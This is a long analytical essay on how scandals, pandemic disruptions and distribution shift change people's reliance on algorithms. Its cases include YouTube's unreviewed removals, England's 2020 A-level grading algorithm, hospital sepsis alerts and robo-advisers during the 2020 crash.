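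The researchers also told participants that the program had no demographic preferences and would judge them only on their qualifications. Participants didn't have to infer that the program was fair, as people do after a real scandal. Choosing a program known to be impartial over a person known to be biased isn't over-reliance. The guarantee may also explain part of the reversal, because the first study gave no such guarantee about its AI. The second study can't rule this out, since it had no group that chose between the program and an unbiased human.

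The third study offered no such guarantee, and the preference didn't reverse. In it, 318 people imagined being retail managers applying for a new job and chose whether the store's current manager or an AI would interview them and make the decision. Some read that they worked for a prestigious store and that people in the industry respected them. Others read that their store was insignificant and that people looked down on them. In the respected group, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% in the other group, so most people who expected disrespect still chose the human.

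This story may not be about bias, because an interviewer could have good reasons to prefer someone with experience in a large store. Participants who imagined the insignificant store agreed more strongly that other candidates were better qualified, so some may have chosen the AI to avoid an embarrassing conversation.

Nobody in these studies had a real job or loan at stake. Claudy and colleagues suggest that companies could let employees choose whether a human or an AI decides on their promotions or bonuses. They also expect people who benefit from favouritism to resist handing decisions to a machine. After a scandal about favouritism in hiring, well-connected applicants might therefore want to keep human managers while everyone else prefers software. A survey that reported only the average response could miss both reactions.

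### Betrayal by a financial adviser

A scandal can also make people fear betrayal, which may bother them more than the money they stand to lose. Economists call this betrayal aversion. Kormylo (2023), in *A Jagged Little Pill*, a dissertation, examined whether people feel it towards algorithms, and the study later appeared in a journal as *Till Tech Do Us Part*. Kormylo's model, put in words, is that a person uses an adviser when

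gain in expected return > risk aversion × added variance + probability of betrayal × emotional cost of betrayal

Variance here measures how much returns fluctuate. If the emotional discomfort is great enough, people will turn down an adviser who would have made them richer. The experiment tested whether people feel less of this discomfort when the adviser is an algorithm.

The 275 participants, recruited online, joined a video call and played 40 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round, they either decided for themselves how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide. For some, the adviser was an algorithm. For others, it was a professionally dressed business student on the call, whom the experimenter introduced as Brandon. Brandon submitted the same algorithm's recommendations, so both advisers gave identical advice. All participants learned that people who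 used the adviser earned more on average.

After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser would occasionally over-invest on purpose, even when the market might be bad. Others read that it would occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest received no warning. The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds:

| | No warning | Accidental errors | Deliberate over-investment |
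|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 45.1% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Algorithm | 40.6% | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points (p = 0.023) but did not reduce use of the algorithm. The two warnings are not fully comparable, since over-investing sounds more costly than an unspecified error. But participants read the same warning about the algorithm and kept using it, so fear of losing money can't be the whole explanation. When Kormylo repeated the experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser, the warning reduced use of the adviser by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.091) and again did not reduce use of the algorithm.

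People who read the betrayal warning about Brandon earned an average of $2.15 less than those who read no warning, a loss of about a fifth from the latter group's $10.29 (p = 0.072). The students lost almost the same amount (p = 0.003). Both groups lost money by rejecting good advice, so their mistake was to rely too little on a person. Participants did not rely too much on the algorithm, which they used in fewer than half of the rounds although it invested better than they did.

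The experiment also doesn't show that people who fear betrayal by humans turn to machines. Each participant had only one adviser, so none could switch from Brandon to the algorithm. Use of the algorithm was 5.6 points higher with the betrayal warning than without any warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, people seem to have ignored the warning about the algorithm. This did them no harm in the experiment, because the expected return was the same with or without the risk of betrayal. But a real bank could program its software to recommend funds with high fees. A customer who left a human adviser over hidden commissions might accept the same recommendation from the software because she doesn't think software can betray her.

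This apparent immunity may not extend to every machine. Participants had met Brandon but saw the algorithm only as a graphic on a screen, and Kormylo suggests that meeting him may have raised their expectations of him. People might likewise expect more loyalty from a friendly chatbot than from a graphic.

People can also feel betrayed by an object meant to protect them. Kormylo describes a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second airbag, although it roughly halved the total risk.

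### Students who distrust people

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose more broadly that people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. They call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia how much they trusted different kinds of adviser. The students then read 30 questions, such as how to find out when the light bulb was invented or what to do if they wanted revenge on someone. For each question, they chose to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

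Overall, the students chose adults 35% of the time and chatbots 28% of the time. In one group of nine questions, which included factual ones, they chose chatbots about 74% of the time. For three questions on which most students preferred the chatbot, the researchers used the students' backgrounds and earlier trust ratings to train a model to predict who would choose it. Lower trust in priests, peers and adults made the model more likely to predict the chatbot.

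These models didn't predict much. When comparing a random student who chose the chatbot with a random student who didn't, the three models gave the first a higher score 54%, 61% and 63% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas instead emphasise average precision, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But any model scores high on this measure when nearly everyone makes the same choice, and the other reported figures imply that about 80% of the students chose the chatbot on each question. Someone who predicted "chatbot" for every student would therefore have been right about 80% of the time and scored about 0.8 on average precision, while the models were right between 61% and 71% of the time.

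Only about 11 students chose a different adviser on each of these questions, so the patterns the models found may be partly due to chance. Knowing what contributed to a prediction is also of limited use if the prediction is barely better than a guess.

Even a very accurate model wouldn't show that distrust in people causes trust in AI. The effect might run the other way, with good answers from chatbots making students less impressed with the answers they get from adults. The question format also matters, because a student who doesn't trust adults or priests has only three other advisers to choose from. Like the pharmacy customer who thinks less of the pharmacist, she may pick the machine more often without trusting it more.

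The study also compared different students at one point in time. A student who has distrusted adults for years may behave differently from one who lost trust in them last week. Researchers could test the effect of a scandal with a salience manipulation. Some students would read about misconduct by teachers and others about something unrelated, and then all of them would get both right and wrong answers from a chatbot.

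### Software trained on a biased institution's records

After a scandal about prejudice, an institution may offer software as the remedy. But software trained on the institution's past decisions can reproduce the prejudice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and that half of each group is qualified. The managers hire 45 of the 50 qualified men, 30 of the 50 qualified women and nobody else. A program that copied these decisions perfectly would be 100% accurate when checked against the company's records. But like the managers, it would correctly classify only 95% of the men and 80% of the women as qualified or unqualified. Hiding each applicant's sex from the program might not help if other details in the application, such as hobbies or schools, reveal it.

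Bribes and favours differ from prejudice because they don't usually appear in an application. If a manager hires a poorly qualified cousin, the records contain little that would lead a program trained on them to do the same for someone else's cousin. The program could be fairer than the people who made the records, provided that bribery was rare and that those who paid didn't share some other trait, such as an expensive address. So a scandal about bribes may be a better reason to switch to such a program than a scandal about prejudice.

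Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that biased data can make AI biased, and that people's trust in a system may depend on whether they trust whoever set it up. Someone who has just learned that a company discriminated for years might not trust the company's software either.

Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads in this way. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022) compared human and algorithmic managers in supportive and abusive workplaces. In supportive workplaces, people trusted the algorithm less than the human, partly because it seemed to care less about them. In abusive workplaces, they distrusted both equally rather than preferring the algorithm.

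A scandal involving one person may have a different effect from one that implicates the whole institution. If a town's planning officer takes bribes, residents may welcome software that assesses planning applications, but they have good reason to be suspicious of it if the mayor organised the bribery and also chose the software.

A real scandal in a town that uses software to assess applications could provide better evidence than imaginary job interviews. Researchers could compare the town with a neighbouring one that uses the same software but had no scandal, and check whether residents became less likely to challenge the software's mistakes. They would need to know whether the scandal had changed the kinds of applications people submitted. The comparison would work only if residents of both towns could still ask for a human decision.

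## Forced switching: what people and firms adopted in the pandemic

In spring 2020, many people could no longer deal with a person. Branches and offices closed, and the staff who could still work often had far more to do. Use of an automated system can jump under these conditions even if nobody trusts it more than before.

In the pharmacy example, asking the pharmacist had an expected loss of 5 and using the terminal had one of 8, so the customer queued. If the authorities close the counter, and taking the medicines without any advice has an expected loss of 20, she uses the terminal. She would still use it if she came to believe that its error rate had doubled to 16%, so her use can rise while her trust falls. A longer queue could also make her switch. If waiting adds a loss of 4, the total for the pharmacist is 9, which makes the terminal slightly better.

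*Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) describes a case of this second kind. Gram Vaani runs voice forums that people in India reach by telephone. During the first months of lockdown, over a million people used them and left more than 20,000 recordings, many about food shortages or being stranded far from home. The moderators couldn't keep up, so Gram Vaani rushed out an early version of some automated tools. A phone menu asked callers whether they needed emergency help or wanted to contribute a report, and in some areas the system passed recordings straight to local volunteers. Moderators welcomed the lighter workload, but they hardly needed to trust a machine's judgement because the callers sorted their own messages.

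The person who chooses an automated system is often not the one affected by its mistakes. A company can replace its reviewers with software, and a minister can order schools to use a formula. The increase in use then reflects the options open to the company or the minister, and may not show what customers or pupils think of the system.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and people then check many of them. In March 2020, it sent many of its reviewers home. Platform companies said that, for privacy and legal reasons, moderators couldn't do this work from home, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, so sending them home removed much of the human review.

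YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have removed only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it chose to let its software remove more videos unchecked, knowing that some of them broke no rules. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, said machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users.

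YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first. The company calls this more than double, but it is about 1.9 times. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy. These removals included dares and other videos that were posted innocently but might endanger children.

Each wrong removal is a case of relying on software that was wrong. Whether the policy as a whole was a mistake depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. It makes sense to remove a video when

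probability that it breaks the rules × harm from leaving it up > probability that it doesn't × harm from removing it

If leaving a harmful video up is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, YouTube should remove any video with more than a 20% chance of breaking the rules. Most videos just above that threshold are harmless, so a company could remove many harmless videos without overestimating its software's accuracy.

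YouTube also tried to make wrong removals less harmful. It stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. These steps suggest that YouTube did not trust its software too much. People can still dispute how it weighed the harms, because YouTube made that judgment while uploaders suffered much of the harm. *The State of AI Ethics Report* raised concerns about legitimate sources of COVID-19 information, which lost content and then had to go through a laborious review to restore it.

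The appeals provide some evidence of how accurate the removals were. YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators* puts the number of appeals in the second quarter at around 320,000. YouTube says that this number had doubled since the previous quarter and that the success rate had doubled too, which gives these rough figures:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
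| Appeals | about 160,000 | about 320,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | about 160,000 |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removed | about 7 | about 14 |

If the staff who handled appeals judged them correctly, the figures show only that at least 1.4% of removals were wrong. About half of appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals, because uploaders appealed against fewer than 3% of them and presumably did so more often when they thought they had a good case. Suppose that 10% of removals were wrong, and that uploaders appealed against 14% of the wrong ones and 1.6% of the right ones. YouTube would then have received about 320,000 appeals, and about half would have succeeded. The result would be almost the same if 30% of removals were wrong and uploaders appealed against 4.7% of those and 2% of the rest.

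The doubled success rate doesn't prove that the error rate doubled either. Uploaders who had received no strike had less reason to appeal, so those who still did may have had unusually strong cases. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline because it included the first weeks of the new arrangement. Appeals about removed videos don't measure how many harmful ones the software missed.

Accuracy still probably fell considerably. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the company had removed just 2 million such videos without review, they would have made up about 18% of the second quarter's removals. In September 2020, the Financial Times reported that a significant proportion of the removed videos broke no rules, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020). By then, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

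### Downloads of finance apps

Bank customers also had fewer chances to deal with people. Fu and Mishra (2022), in *Fintech in the time of COVID-19*, used mobile data from a globally representative sample and found that the spread of the virus and the lockdowns caused a sizeable increase in downloads of finance apps. The University of Melbourne's *Helping prepare and adapt to rapid change in digital finance* puts the increase in the daily download rate at between 21% and 26%.

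The Economics Observatory's *The global impact of Covid-19 on fintech adoption* describes an earlier version of the study, in which the researchers compared downloads with previous trends to allow for growth already under way. They also used data from many countries (71 in a working paper from May 2020), so one bank's advertising or one country's new rules could hardly explain the overall result. Events that affected many countries at once are harder to rule out. For example, share prices fell sharply in March 2020, and some people may have downloaded trading apps to buy cheap shares.

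Customers chose these apps themselves, though sometimes with few alternatives. Whether they knew how accurate the apps were matters little, because a banking app mainly carries a customer's instructions to the bank. Someone who pays a bill on her phone gives the same instruction she would have given at the counter, and she has no automated advice to accept or question. Some finance apps do automate decisions, such as robo-advisers that choose investments, but the overall download figure doesn't separate them from the rest. The study is therefore good evidence that a shock can speed up the adoption of technology, but it provides almost none about over-reliance.

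A download is also only a first step. *Uptake and adoption of the NHS App in England* covers an app for patients of the National Health Service. It counts 8.5 million downloads between January 2019 and May 2021 but only 4.4 million registrations, so about half of the downloads didn't lead to a registered user. (Some people may have downloaded the app more than once.)

The health app also shows how much adoption can depend on need. Downloads jumped by about 532,000 at the start of the first lockdown. They rose far more in May 2021, when the app began to offer the COVID Pass as proof of vaccination. The app had 2.67 million downloads that month, four times as many as in April, and nearly half of all its registrations since January 2019. Patients' trust in the app is unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks, and many of them probably downloaded it because they needed the pass.

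Fu and Mishra found that established financial firms grew the most early in the pandemic. This fits a similar explanation, since these firms would gain if their existing customers were moving routine business from branches to phones. Large technology companies and newer finance firms later outperformed them. Closed branches explain this less well, because a customer who only wanted to replace her branch could use her own bank's app. Some people may have become more willing to try other services once they were used to banking by phone.

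### Exam grades without exams

The pandemic also led England to use an algorithm to set A-level grades. A levels are school-leaving exams, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020, the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with students spaced apart or, failing that, delaying them. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that calculated grades had been its worst-case option, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). The education secretary chose calculated grades anyway and directed Ofqual to prevent excessive grade inflation.

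Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers gave each student the grade they thought she would have achieved, and ranked their school's students in each subject. The algorithm then predicted how many of each grade the school should get, based on its recent results and on how well the current students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. It assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

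In one of Ofqual's examples, 89 students at a school had taken a subject over three years, of whom 6 got an A*, the highest grade, 11 got an A and 21 got a B. A class of 30 with similar earlier results would receive about two A*s, four As and seven Bs. If ten of them were good enough for an A, about four would get a lower grade. The grades teachers proposed made no difference in a class of this size. They counted for more in small groups, where the school had too few past results to be reliable.

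Ofqual tested the method on the 2019 exams. It predicted the exact grade for 68% of history students, 61% of maths students and 27% of those taking Italian, and in most subjects more than 90% of predictions were within one grade. But teachers hadn't ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by the exam results it was trying to predict. UnHerd (2020) compares this to using the finishing order to predict a horse race. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, George Constantinides, a professor at Imperial College London, said that ranking students this way led Ofqual to overestimate the algorithm's accuracy.

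Accuracy also depended on group size. Duong's *How bad were Ofqual's grades* puts the chance of a wrong biology grade at almost 35% in a group of 49 students and 45% in a group of 24. "Wrong" here means different from the exam grade, and some of the difference comes from the exams themselves, since a student may get unlucky questions or a strict examiner. Ofqual pointed out that its algorithm predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given. This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it was because it relies on the tests with borrowed rankings. Unlike the algorithm, an examiner also reads the student's own answers.

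Students received their calculated grades on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 A-level entries. The algorithm's grade was lower than the teachers' in 39.1% of them, the same in 58.7% and higher in 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, though 3.3% of entries fell by two, according to Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020). Ofqual's counts imply that about 184,000 of the 274,566 students, or 67%, had at least one grade lowered. This share is higher than the share of entries lowered because many students take several subjects.

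These reductions weren't all mistakes. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, which suggests teachers had been generous on average. Taylor gave MPs an example of why individual students could still feel wronged. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them will miss it in a normal year. The algorithm had to select those 200 in advance. It could get the total right and still take an A away from many students who would have earned one.

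On 17 August, four days after the results, the authorities gave in and awarded each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. As a result, 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the teachers' grades. The change also inflated grades, with the share at A or above 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

The change also did not resolve one of the main complaints about the algorithm, that it favoured private schools. Small groups are more common at those schools, and the algorithm gave more weight to teachers' generous grades in small groups. In 2019, the share of entries with an A or A* was 21.4 percentage points higher at private schools than at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for students aged 16 to 19. The gap was 26.7 points with the calculated grades and 28.9 with the final grades.

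Ofqual (2020) apologised in a written statement to MPs, but argued that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had been given no chance to show what they could do. Students were originally given the option of sitting exams in the autumn, but schools stayed closed for longer than expected and universities didn't hold places open. Ofqual also noted that 89% of respondents to its consultation had agreed with the aims of its statistical approach. That support may have been sincere, since people can approve of results on average more easily than they can accept a lower grade themselves.

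Ofqual has an obvious interest in blaming the whole idea rather than its own design. In its favour, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned their statistical models, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) describes. But all four models combined similar information, so their failure is weak evidence of how people would have received a very different one. The Office for Statistics Regulation also criticises how few individual results people checked before results day. Ofqual knew that one group was at risk, able students at schools with poor past results, who accounted for about 0.2% of grades, but it left them to appeal. Checking the most extreme cases beforehand would have helped some of these students, though probably not most of the 67% who had a grade lowered.

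Excessive trust in the algorithm doesn't explain why it was used, since Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had acknowledged from the outset that the grades would be nothing like as accurate as exams. If it would have been safe to hold exams, the government passed over a better option, but its mistake would have been to overestimate the danger of exams, as the pharmacy customer overestimates the risk in the queue. The teachers' grades were also available, but nobody could say whether they were more accurate for individual students, because Ofqual had no earlier grades of this kind to test.

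### When the human option returned

If the pharmacy customer used the terminal only because the counter was closed, she should go back to the pharmacist when the counter reopens. But she might keep using the terminal out of habit or because it worked well, as might people who tried a robot only to avoid infection. She might also stay because she has already learned to use it, or because the pharmacy has cut staff and the queue is longer. Similarly, a firm that buys software in an emergency might keep it because it has already paid for the installation and going back could cost more.

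This makes it more likely that people kept the finance apps. Installing an app and proving one's identity takes effort once, and later payments take very little. The later growth of newer finance firms also suggests that the shift was more than a brief reaction to closed branches. However, download counts don't measure continued use, and new downloads could fall even while everyone who already had an app used it heavily.

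YouTube's practice of removing videos without human review was more clearly a stopgap, although human review returned gradually. The company said it was sending returning reviewers where they would have the most impact, so software may have kept more of the work elsewhere. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* gives a revised figure of 26,483 reinstated videos for July to September 2023, far below the roughly 160,000 of spring 2020. The drop fits a return to more careful removals, but fewer removals or fewer appeals could also explain it. The same log records a June 2020 change in how YouTube counted appeals, which complicates comparisons with earlier years.

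England could drop the exam algorithm within days because every student already had a grade from her teachers, so nobody had to be rehired or retrained. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to put "our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a similar backlash, even where they would help. If it was right, the most lasting effect of this forced switch could be that officials rely on algorithms too little.

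## When a shock changes how accurate the machine is

Ofqual designed its exam algorithm for the emergency, but most of the software that hospitals and investors used in 2020 was older and based on data from before COVID-19. When new cases differ from those in a system's data, its error rate can rise even though nobody has changed the program. Statisticians call this mismatch *distribution shift*. It raised the pharmacy terminal's error rate when customers began taking a medicine missing from its database, and it can turn justified reliance into over-reliance even if nobody's trust changes.

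At YouTube, by contrast, wrong removals probably increased because fewer people were checking, and the software may have been as accurate as before. People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a system that still works well in the new conditions.

### Fever and sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals use software to spot it early, and fever is one of the signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very simple program raises an alert for every patient with a fever, in a hospital with 1,000 patients:

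| | Before the epidemic | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with bacterial sepsis | 50, of whom 40 have a fever | 50, of whom 40 have a fever |
| Patients with the new virus | None | 300, of whom 210 have a fever |
| Other patients | 950, of whom 95 have a fever | 650, of whom 65 have a fever |
| Alerts | 135 | 315 |
| Alerts that are right | 40 (30%) | 40 (13%) |

The program still catches 40 of the 50 sepsis cases, so a doctor who checked only for missed cases would notice no change. But a nurse who answers an alert is now less than half as likely to find sepsis.

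*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, lists many other causes of such a mismatch, including new scanners, new billing incentives and new treatments. Another is a celebrity's diagnosis, after which people with few or no symptoms may come in to be examined. So a change in perceived risk can make medical software less accurate even if the disease hasn't changed, because the worried people who come in are unlike the patients in the program's data.

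### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The letter's main example is a sepsis model used at the University of Michigan's hospital and made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. In April 2020, the hospital switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious" and say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

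Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that the same model generated in Michigan and three other health systems, before and after the first COVID-19 case in each. Over six weeks, the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then.

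Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients from the wards. Wong and colleagues say that these cancellations and sicker patients among those who remained can together explain the higher share. Cancellations can't explain all of it, because even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from patients who set off more alerts than the usual ones did, many of whom presumably had COVID-19.

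These figures show that the nurses were right about the number of alerts, but not that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they say only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift". The two papers share an author, so it is a little odd that the letter is worded so much more confidently. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so an alert about such a patient may have been correct in the sense that she was in serious danger. It could still have been unhelpful, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

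Whether it makes sense to respond to alerts depends on more than accuracy:

share of alerts that are right × benefit of catching a case early > cost of checking an alert

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of nearly 32,000 hospital stays, a sepsis model gave about six false alerts for every true one. Checking its alerts is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a case is more than about seven times the burden of a check. If an epidemic halves the share of alerts that are right, and a shortage of nurses doubles the burden of each check, the benefit has to be more than about 28 times the original burden. A hospital could therefore be right to switch off alerts that were worth using a month earlier.

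The Michigan model may have been too inaccurate to rely on much even before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan study in which the algorithm missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms. The patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused these errors, although the article attributes them to dataset shift.

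Switching alerts off can also do harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of dying where a sepsis alert system was in place. The studies covered many different systems in emergency departments, and hospitals that install one may improve their care in other ways at the same time. The result is weak evidence about a model that misses most cases, on wards full of patients with a new disease.

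### A risk score for a new disease

The sepsis model was already running when the pandemic arrived, but hospitals also put existing software to a new use. One example is Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores how likely a patient is to get much worse. KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’* summarises a news report from 24 April 2020 that dozens of American hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, while many were still struggling to find out whether it worked for those patients. Normally, a hospital would first have tried it on hundreds of patients and adjusted it. In May, Epic (2020) announced that organisations were finding the model "effective for patients with COVID-19, too".

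Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, independently tested the index on 392 COVID-19 hospital stays between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The researchers examined a high score that 14% of patients reached. Of those patients, 74% deteriorated, typically about a day after first reaching it. But only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated had reached that score.

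The index flagged about 55 patients, of whom about 40 deteriorated. Of the 337 or so it did not flag, about 63 also deteriorated, or nearly one in five. The score was therefore a fairly good guide to which patients to watch most closely, but a doctor who assumed that patients without a high score were safe was over-relying on it.

It isn't clear that COVID-19 made the index worse, because no independent evaluation existed for comparison. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues later tested it on 13,737 patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023). It did acceptably when they judged each score separately, but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. The index may be mediocre at identifying patients who will deteriorate, with or without an epidemic. If the hospitals made a mistake, it was relying on a tool whose accuracy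 they didn't know, rather than failing to notice that a good tool had got worse.

Hospitals had some excuse for using the index before it was properly tested. Beds were short, and waiting would have meant managing without it while patients were dying. Using an untested index can be reasonable if doctors treat it as one more piece of information, but it is harder to defend if it replaces their own examination of the patient. Reports of how many hospitals adopted the index don't show how doctors used it.

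### Models built in a hurry

Other researchers built new models from the first COVID-19 patients. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed those that had appeared by 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It found 66 models, rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none for use. The reported results were often excellent. Models that predicted how patients would fare had reported scores between 0.85 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

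Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, did the same for models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search to early October 2020 found 2,212 papers, of which they judged 415 relevant from the titles and abstracts. Screening the full texts left 319, and 61 of those met their standards of documentation. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

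Several papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who didn't, so a model could score well by recognising a child's chest. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source they had built it on. Another claimed to have used outside data, but that data included images the model had been trained on. A hospital that installed such a model would expose it to a distribution shift on the first day, since its patients would differ from those in the training data.

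The two reviews show that nobody had good grounds for relying on these models, but not that all the models would have failed. Roberts and colleagues excluded most papers because they left out details such as how the researchers had chosen the final model, and a badly described model could still work. The reviews also count publications, and most published models probably never reached a ward, though some did, or at least similar ones did. Reuter reports in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* that hospitals used models with a high risk of bias as cases surged the following winter.

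### Robo-advisers in the 2020 crash

Share prices fell extremely fast in February and March 2020, and one might have expected investment software to perform badly too. Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, studied a robo-adviser, a program that chooses and adjusts a customer's investments. They used daily records from an online platform where people could invest for themselves, use the robo-adviser, or do both. They matched robo-adviser users with similar investors who didn't use it, and compared the two groups' returns after the crash began.

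When markets fell, everyone on a Taiwanese investment platform lost money, but the robo-adviser's users lost significantly less. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024) gives the difference as $1,599 over four weeks for an average portfolio of $43,208, or 3.7%. The program moved into less risky funds, while the human investors kept about as much risk as before. It didn't trade more often than they did. In normal markets, the two groups had earned similar returns.

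Users had chosen the robo-adviser themselves, and matching can't remove every difference between them and other investors. They might have been more cautious, for example. However, Liu and colleagues found that the advantage came from the money the program managed, not the money the same users managed themselves, and general caution would probably have protected both.

The program might not do as well in another crash. Selling risky funds after prices have started to fall helps if prices keep falling, but loses money if they recover the next week. We can't tell from one crash whether the program used a good rule or one that happened to suit March 2020. These investors' costly mistake was to keep their risk the same, so the program helped by acting more like a nervous investor would have. Mochen Yang, one of the researchers, described a different benefit to the newspaper, saying that robo-advisers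 can help amateurs who are likely to panic.

American figures looked worse. The Wealth Advisor's *Robos Underperformed The COVID Crash, So What Good Are They?* reports that 60 automated portfolios trailed a fairly simple mix of investments by about 0.8 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020. Advisor Perspectives' *Robos fail their first big test* (2020), which uses data from the same firm, calls the result an ominous sign for automated advice. Both publications serve human financial advisers, who compete with the software, but that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

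The two findings are compatible because they compare robo-advisers with different things. A robo-adviser can do worse than a simple fixed mix and still do better than its users would by picking funds themselves. For an investor deciding whether to keep using one, the relevant comparison is with what she would actually do instead.

### Why clients leave when markets fall

If a robo-adviser still works properly in a falling market, the danger is that customers will leave it. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Algorithm Aversion*, using data from 2014 to 2018 from Vanguard, a large American investment company. In the service, an algorithm managed the investments and a human adviser explained the plan and answered questions. Vanguard assigned advisers according to their workload, so clients were matched with advisers almost at random.

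The researchers sorted advisers by how many of their other clients had stayed with the service. An adviser's identity had no bearing on the returns. Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, a presentation of the same study, gives estimates that imply these rates of leaving per month:

| | After a month without a fall in the market | After a month in which the market fell |
|---|---|---|
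| Clients of low-retention advisers | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| Clients of high-retention advisers | 0.28% | 0.30% |

With a low-retention adviser, a falling market raised departures by more than a third. With a high-retention adviser, it made almost no difference.

Greig and colleagues explain this with a model in which a client learns about the algorithm from its results. In simplified form:

new estimate of its return = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest return

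The client leaves when her new estimate of the algorithm's advantage no longer makes up for her discomfort with using it. The weight w that she gives the latest result is larger when she is unsure how good the algorithm is. Suppose she expects it to earn her 4 points more than she would earn elsewhere, her discomfort is equivalent to losing 1 point, and the latest result is −6. Her estimate falls to −1 if w is 0.5, so she leaves, but only to 3 if w is 0.1, so she stays. A good human adviser makes her surer of the algorithm at the start, so one bad result lowers her estimate less. The adviser therefore matters most in downturns, when bad results occur.

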